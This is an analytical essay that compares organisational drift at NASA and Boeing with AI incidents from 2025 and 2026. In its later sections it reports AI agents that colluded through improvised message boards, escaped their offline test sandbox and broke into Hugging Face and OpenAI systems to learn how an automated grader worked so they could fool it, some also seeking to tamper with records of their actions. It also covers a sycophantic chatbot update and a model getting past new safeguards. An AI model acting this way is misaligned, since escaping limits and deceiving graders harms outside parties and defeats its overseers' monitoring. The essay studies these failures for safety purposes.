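On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers met to discuss a forecast of temperatures far below 53°F. They recommended against launching in a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Thiokol's staff told the Presidential Commission that a senior Marshall engineer said he was "appalled" by the recommendation and that Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

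Before earlier flights, the contractor had to show that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They could not, because the engineer Roger Boisjoly had photographs of the soot but no figures for how the rings would behave at the forecast temperature. The lack of data, which would normally count against launching, therefore counted in favour of it.

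Better use of the existing data would have helped the Challenger engineers. The managers plotted temperature only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. No one had done this analysis before the launch.

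The NASA officials responsible for the final decision also did not know about the launch constraint, the waivers or Thiokol's first recommendation. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work and the layers of reporting obscure how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides it. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each review mostly confirmed the one before. NASA's safety staff might have asked different questions, but the Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite them to the conference.

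### Did the managers gamble?

People can easily assume that the managers knew the danger and took a chance. Sociologists use the term "amoral calculator" for someone who weighs the pros and cons of breaking a safety rule. The NASA history *Power to Explore* says that early writers on Challenger treated the Commission's findings almost as a crime story. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan, too, had expected to find amoral, calculating managers.

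Vaughan concluded that the people involved believed the shuttle was safe to fly. They had followed NASA's review rules, which convinced them that they had done everything possible. They also halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Those halts are good evidence that they cared about safety, although people who were knowingly taking risks would also have stopped if the danger were great enough.

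Some people did see the danger clearly. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, but testified that he had not told "the right people". The Challenger accident therefore happened partly because people failed to understand a warning and partly because they failed to act on one. Even a sincere belief can be unreasonable if a few hours' work on existing data would have overturned it.

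The right remedy depends on whether managers gamble or deceive themselves. The threat of punishment may deter managers who knowingly take a risk, but it will do little to those who see none. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or took early retirement. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting strikes by insulating foam much as it had accepted O-ring damage. New managers evidently did not prevent a repetition. Vaughan sees this as proof that the causes lay in the organisation. The board that investigated Columbia also drew the parallel with Challenger, but Vaughan worked on its staff, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

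In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan acknowledges that the other explanation, the amoral calculator model, may fit many decisions to break rules. She complains that researchers have gathered little data on how people make these decisions.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

Historical cases cannot easily show whether surviving a danger makes people take it less seriously. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this with fictional space missions. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure, and they suspected that people would count it as a success.

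In one experiment, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, to failure or to a lucky escape. They rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and both better than the one whose mission failed. In another, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on equipment failures, but gave only some of them a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt less at risk and were more inclined to choose the riskier option. The extra paragraph was the only difference between the groups, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any disaster report. But the participants were responding to a story, and no lives depended on their choices.

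People seem to react similarly outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their flood insurance lapse.

It is reasonable to feel somewhat safer after a success. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 79%. If the risk had been 1 in 25, the chance would still have been about 38%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should, after those flights, have put the probability of the higher one at about one in three.

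This calculation also leaves out the condition of the returned boosters. A ring that had lost almost twice the calculated maximum was evidence that the analysis behind that maximum was wrong, whether or not the crew came home. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints should at least have been suspect.

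Near misses can make people more careful as well as more complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People became more careless if they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. The wording of an incident report could influence what colleagues learn from it.

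### Four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. It draws on earlier research for four mechanisms that let organisations drift into danger, and looks for each in AI development.

| Mechanism | How it works | Where Barkett and colleagues see it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and rivals make safety checks look like delays, and those who urge caution have to prove the danger | Competition among developers and between the United States and China |
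| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Benchmark scores and uneventful releases, which make it harder to argue for stricter standards |
| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and layers of reporting keep information from those who could act on it | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information, and red-team findings may not change a release |
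| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

The Boeing 737 MAX is their main example of eroded oversight. When its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing modified the existing 737 because a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. Regulators could certify the modified plane as a variant, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. But its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

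Boeing originally intended MCAS to act only in rare situations. During development, the company gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each time someone judged the change acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push their noses down.

The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. After decades of mostly successful collaboration, trust had replaced independent checks. Congressional investigators found that the agency's managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing treated the system's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence of safety. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about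 the differences. An AI developer might make a similar mistake by citing an old model's record as evidence that a more capable one is safe.

### How well does the comparison fit AI companies?

The parallel with self-certification is the most convincing part of the argument. Barkett and colleagues also point out that the expertise needed to judge frontier models grows mainly inside the companies that build them, so even a willing regulator would have trouble checking a developer's claims. "Erosion" is a poor name for the problem, though, because AI never had strong independent oversight to lose.

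They also claim that AI companies face all four mechanisms at once, whereas each historical case involved only one. But Vaughan describes all four at NASA: schedule pressure, past success, structural secrecy, and an internal safety office that depended on NASA for its money and authority and could not run its own tests. If NASA faced the same combination, it does not make the AI companies' situation new.

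Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster, so their observations of AI companies are consistent with normalisation but do not prove it. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen in an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure a worn O-ring, while an odd answer from a model may be a warning or ordinary behaviour. AI developers also discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but they concede that this is hard to verify. They also say that they partly conflate companies with states.

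One proposed test compares successive versions of companies' safety policies. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety, while if it is drifting, its rules should loosen after competitive events such as a rival's release. The test is sensible, but frontier developers release models every few months and incidents occur in between, so nearly any revision will come soon after both kinds of event. Researchers may struggle to separate their effects without internal documents.

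### How often is drift harmless?

Researchers study Challenger and the 737 MAX because they ended in disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow observed that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not fail. NASA's managers made the same mistake when they plotted temperature only for the damaged flights.

Studying only disasters can make drift look like a stronger warning sign than it is. Suppose ten organisations had disasters, and all ten had drifted beforehand. Among 1,000 similar organisations without a disaster, 900 had also drifted. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find drift every time, yet only 10 of the 910 drifting organisations, about 1%, had a disaster.

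Barkett and colleagues chose their cases for the quality of the records, and say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that drift is widespread, but since disasters in these industries are rare, most drift probably continues for long periods without great harm. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to compare organisations that drifted and stayed safe with those that drifted and failed, but Barkett and colleagues note that organisations that have not failed rarely release the necessary records.

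Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. An investigator knows which anomaly destroyed the shuttle, but NASA's engineers saw many on every mission, and grounding the fleet for each one would have ended the programme. They could still have asked for a proper analysis whenever damage exceeded their own limit, which happened much less often. An AI company could similarly write down what it expects before a release and investigate results that differ, but this works only for behaviour that someone thought to measure.

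### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow doubted that better attention to warnings could prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee or understand at the time. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off the next, operators have no time to intervene. He called the resulting failures system accidents and considered them inevitable, however good the safety devices.

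His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators acted on confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings. Their training had not covered that combination of faults. Barkett and colleagues think normalisation of deviance also contributed, because staff had for years dealt with small faults informally, without systematic reports or analysis.

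High-reliability researchers, who study organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, disagree that such accidents are inevitable. Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Challenger were foreseeable, because people knew of the hazards and did not act. Nick Pidgeon, Turner's later co-author, criticised Perrow's theory because he found its concepts of complexity and coupling hard to apply and hard to tell apart.

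Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable covered only a minority of them. He thought most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and later wrote that the vast majority of disasters have organisational and social causes. Learning to read warnings is worthwhile for those accidents. For the rest, his theory points to slowing the system down so that people have time to step in. An AI agent that needs a person's approval before acting on outside systems is more loosely coupled than one that can take hundreds of steps before anyone looks.

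## What have AI companies missed, and what have they foreseen?

The commission that investigated Challenger could call NASA's managers to testify, but outsiders who want to know how an AI company handled a warning depend mostly on what the company publishes, leaks to journalists and occasional reports by independent researchers. These sources cover four cases from 2025 and 2026 well enough to compare them. In 2025 OpenAI released a chatbot update that flattered its users, and in 2026 it failed to stop models under test from breaking into Hugging Face. In the other two cases, companies prepared for the harm. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in case a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI slowed the release of a model that might make serious cyberattacks much easier.

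### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

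OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were studying related behaviour such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made their work part of its pre-release checks. None of those checks specifically tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI put the update through its usual process. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Employees who knew the Model Spec well also spent time talking to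 the model, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check".

Some of these expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

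The good results were less independent of the model's training than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on it. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the sycophancy may have come from the combination.

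By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It adjusted the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also admitted that it had not treated people's growing use of ChatGPT for very personal advice as a priority.

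The company mainly saw signs without understanding them. Like Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, its testers had no figures to offer, and the decision-makers trusted measurements over impressions. But the company had also failed to act on a problem it understood, since it had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It launched many agents, each meant to work offline and alone. Instead, the agents exchanged messages through a shared software service, got onto the internet, and used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a full account in a technical report, along with a summary,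 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using such a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and OpenAI does not explain why.

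The agents used the software service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, removed the login details the agents had shared, blocked the route to administrator access and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response were not aware of the original board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days before the incident.

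The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. By the following day staff had connected the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. Without the attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found an OpenAI address in their records.

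OpenAI had a suitable monitoring method but was not using it on these tests. Its chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, in which capable models had access to tools and sensitive systems. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards for ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, to measure what the models could do at full strength. As a result, the test ran with fewer protections than the public product.

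OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By then, investigators had used their knowledge of the incident to improve detection of this behaviour, so this is not quite evidence of what the earlier monitors would have caught. OpenAI estimates that the new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

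Some employees had apparently worried about the gap beforehand. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all security concerns seriously.

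All three failures appear in this case. OpenAI had planned for a model making unauthorised connections, but apparently not for hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. *Let It Flow* had already described an agent setting off a firewall, but it described only one agent. Staff saw signs of cooperation in May and June but did not understand what the signs meant. If the newspaper describes the emails accurately, two employees understood the lack of monitoring and told executives, who did not act on it.

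The way information moved inside OpenAI also fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA. One team knew about the message board in May and other staff knew in June, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it.

Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of all such training, and of all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test. But in late September, DT Next reported, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier undetected cases.

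### What OpenAI and METR each reported

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

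OpenAI's technical report and METR give different accounts of the agents' goal. The technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They expected an automated marker to check how they had reached each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's shorter summary is close to METR's account, and adds that OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

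If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could prevent a repeat largely by guarding the answers better, but if they were trying to deceive whatever judged them, it has reason to worry about every test it relies on, including safety tests. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Those it examined were trying to fool the automated marker, not people.

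Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave its agents. METR also reported that these instructions clearly limited agents to one particular weakness in each target and said that other methods would fail. Vague instructions therefore do not explain the cheating.

METR could add little about the organisational failures. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the sighting in May and the discovery on 19 July. OpenAI and METR also agreed not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal investigation. METR does report that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The researchers may have known this in May or worked it out after the break-in.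 If they knew in May, more people had the crucial information than OpenAI's account suggests.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting choices. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material.

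Fortune later reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. One of the three, who had been METR's technical contact, said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The three denied wrongdoing and wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. Outsiders cannot settle who is right about the reasons, but even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who have seen colleagues leave so abruptly may hesitate to report the next odd thing they notice.

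### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds for its models. It requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when Anthropic has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. One threshold concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the stronger safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3.

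When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it judged that the model did not need Level 3 protection but that models in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the safeguards in place in anticipation of later models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3, although it said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model required that level.

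The new safeguards included automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous information about weapons. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. Because the weights are very large, this limit would make copying them slow and give staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

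The filters in these safeguards use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic aimed them narrowly at sustained help with building a weapon, rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. It said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Nobody can say whether the safeguards prevented an attack, because nobody knows whether Opus 4 could have helped with one. Even so, Anthropic anticipated a harm, prepared for it and changed its product. But it left the contractor platforms, which ran without the biological weapons filters, out of its risk report. This shows that a company can identify the right hazard and overlook some of the people who could cause it.

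### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

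In early August 2026 OpenAI was testing an upcoming model called Astra. After a few days of strong results and expert assessments, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a related commitment to pause training.

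On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it considered good enough for release. In a set of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cyber features only to a small group, which according to Fortune (2026) included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

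OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into a routine test within six weeks, which is fast by the standards of aviation. Researchers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But a model that behaves well in a copy of the last accident may still cause a different one, and DT Next reported another escape only weeks later.

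It is uncertain how much credit the framework deserves for the delay. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra seventeen days after admitting its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and gave both as reasons for slowing down. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but after the publicity OpenAI would probably have been careful with a model that was better at hacking, even without the framework. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had reached it, and decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

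### A name, a threshold and an owner

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two pairs is that companies foresaw harms that already had a name, a threshold for action and someone responsible for acting.

| Case | Name in advance | Threshold for action | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, the Model Spec discouraged it | None | Unclear, because OpenAI reviewed behaviour less formally than safety |
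| Hugging Face break-in | In part, as unauthorised network activity | No set triggers for misbehaving models | On-call staff, without clear rules on who must take part or could stop a run |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Written down, and doubt was enough to trigger it | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Astra's cyber abilities | Yes, since 2023 | Written down, and OpenAI acted on doubt | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to its leaders |

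Naming a harm was not enough to make companies act on it. Sycophancy had a name, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but nothing obliged anyone to measure it or to stop a release because of it. Thresholds mattered more, particularly when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, and in early August OpenAI had not shown that Astra was, but both companies treated the doubt as a reason for more protection. When OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, and when its security staff saw agents using an improvised message board, OpenAI took no such precaution. The burden of proof shifted in the same way at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch.

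However, neither of the foreseen harms was new. People worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before chatbots existed, and both companies had written these hazards into their frameworks. These cases therefore show that a developer can prepare for a hazard on its list, but not that it can recognise an unlisted one.

Listing a risk as a category can even give false comfort. OpenAI's framework included cybersecurity when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company was running ExploitGym to measure that risk. But tests like this measure what a model could do, mainly so that OpenAI can design safeguards before releasing the model to people who might misuse it. Here the model itself caused the harm, during the test. In September OpenAI described two routes to serious harm, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, and stressed that the second also applies during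 development.

The two pairs may also differ because some harms are easier to measure than others, which has little to do with management. A tester can count how many security flaws a model exploits, so it is fairly easy to write a threshold for hacking ability. It is harder to decide how much agreement is too much, or how many notes between agents amount to a conspiracy. Companies may find it easier to set thresholds for harms they would have noticed anyway. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would compare similar behavioural problems at companies that had set a threshold for them and companies that had not.

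### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads these timelines already knows how they end. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement by giving people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, and telling some of them an outcome. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when it was false. Being told an outcome also changed which details they thought were relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect, and overestimated how likely they would have thought the outcome without being told.

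The alert of 27 June now stands out because it came before a break-in. On the day, it was one report of odd behaviour during a test in which OpenAI expected agents to probe for weaknesses. The company has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed that month. Its own documents differ on whether it should have responded earlier. The technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day uses "should".

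The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found in September that OpenAI's agents had been sending suspicious files to Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He called it a missed chance to prevent the later attack. But he was looking months afterwards, when it was known which agents to look for and which company they had attacked. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but the researchers say the activity went beyond what the company had described, even though it had by then spent weeks investigating with every reason to be thorough. That suggests the early signs were hard to pick out.

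Some criticisms hold up even without knowledge of what happened to Hugging Face. On 5 July OpenAI's responders had already found an intruder with administrator control over a service on the company's own network. They closed the route they knew about, and the tests restarted two days later, before OpenAI understood what its agents had been doing.

One can also assess the decision of 27 June without assuming that staff should have foreseen the break-in. Suppose that only one such alert in fifty precedes a serious breach, and that stopping the test gives staff enough time to find the fault. Stopping is unnecessary 49 times out of 50, but it is still the better policy if a breach does more than fifty times as much damage as a pause. The June alert concerned one test run, whereas the breach led, among other things, to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models. The company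 has not published figures for either, but the breach plausibly did more than fifty times as much damage as a pause would have.

Warnings that people wrote down before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight. The employees' emails about monitoring are one example, and the testers' comments on GPT-4o are another if OpenAI kept a record of them. Even these can mislead, because journalists quote the warnings that came true. An executive who received two emails about monitoring may have received forty about other dangers that never appeared.

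### Unreported successes and failures

The public also sees a distorted sample of cases. Harms that reach millions of users or another company's servers are hard to keep quiet, but problems that testers notice and engineers quickly fix seldom become news. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacking it has observed, in which models earn rewards in ways their trainers did not intend. It may also have held back several updates because its testers felt uneasy about them. If it often held updates back for that reason, the GPT-4o release was an exception, and thresholds matter less than the four cases suggest.

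In at least one publicly reported case, OpenAI decided not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to DT Next. Staff warnings had not had that effect with GPT-4o. The decision came in late September 2026, after two months of public scrutiny, so it may not reflect OpenAI's usual practice.

OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders found them, according to the Reuters story. Two people familiar with the matter said that in an incident involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees did not realise their AI was responsible until an AI safety group discovered the activity. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests.

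The four cases cannot show how often companies foresee harm, because we don't know how many successes went unreported or how many failures went undiscovered. Companies also have an interest in publicising their successes. Anthropic and OpenAI both described their preparations around the launch of a powerful new model, when a reputation for caution is useful. To measure foresight fairly, researchers would need a dated record of every concern staff raised before a release, including the mistaken ones, and of what the company did about each.

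## Does competition reduce the effort firms put into foresight?

OpenAI's executives reportedly cited the release schedule when two employees warned them about unmonitored tests. Competition may explain the hurry, but a company without rivals might also hurry to please investors or because its staff were excited about a new model. Showing that competition itself weakens foresight requires a theory of how it would do so and evidence from firms facing different levels of competition.

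### How a race could weaken the reasons to be safe

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out such a theory in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they worked at OpenAI. A profit-seeking firm has reasons to make safe products even if nobody in it cares about safety. Customers pay more for safe products and avoid firms with a bad reputation, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties. Many employees also want to avoid doing harm, but Askell and colleagues mostly leave this out to examine a pessimistic case.

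They think these incentives are weaker for AI than for older products. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and often the regulator and the developer can't either. Many harms fall on third parties, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a biased tool. Others, such as declining trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one company.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose at most $1 trillion.

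Competition also gives firms a reason to spend less on safety. A firm will spend on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. When coming first pays much more than coming second, a dollar spent on speed earns more, so the firm stops spending on safety sooner. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals become less likely to win and have a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have cut testing, they are in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. At worst, they could keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything.

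The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. A latecomer can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulation to settle. It can also learn from the leader's accidents.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they still test their drugs. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. If so, the effect of competition depends on how much of the harm a firm has to pay for.

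### The race in numbers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a mathematical model of such a race in *To regulate or not*. Two teams work towards a large prize, and each can take safety precautions or skip them. A team that skips them moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The full model also includes the cost of precautions, earnings along the way and the chance of getting caught skipping them. The calculation below leaves these out because they matter little when the prize is large and close.

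Suppose a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one (s = 1.5) but has a 60% chance of disaster (p = 60%). The prize is worth 100 a month when spread over the length of a careful race, so two careful teams can expect 50 a month each. A careless team always beats a careful one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 a month. But it avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so it can expect 60. Two careless teams can expect 30 each.

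| Expected monthly gain for one team | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Team is careless | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. But if both are careless they get 30 each, when they could have had 50.

Two careful teams do better than two careless ones when 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s

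To find which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whoever is doing better. Careful behaviour is then the more likely to take over if it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. In units of the prize, the condition is ½ + 0 > s(1 − p) + ½s(1 − p), which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that careful behaviour spreads on its own. Between the two thresholds, careless behaviour spreads even though the teams would be better off if all were careful.

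The upper part of this range, from 67% to 78%, differs from the rest because a team that could trust its rival to be careful would have no reason to cheat. At a risk of 70%, for example, a careless team can expect only 45 against a careful rival, so it would do better to be careful too. Against a careless rival, it would still do better to be careless.

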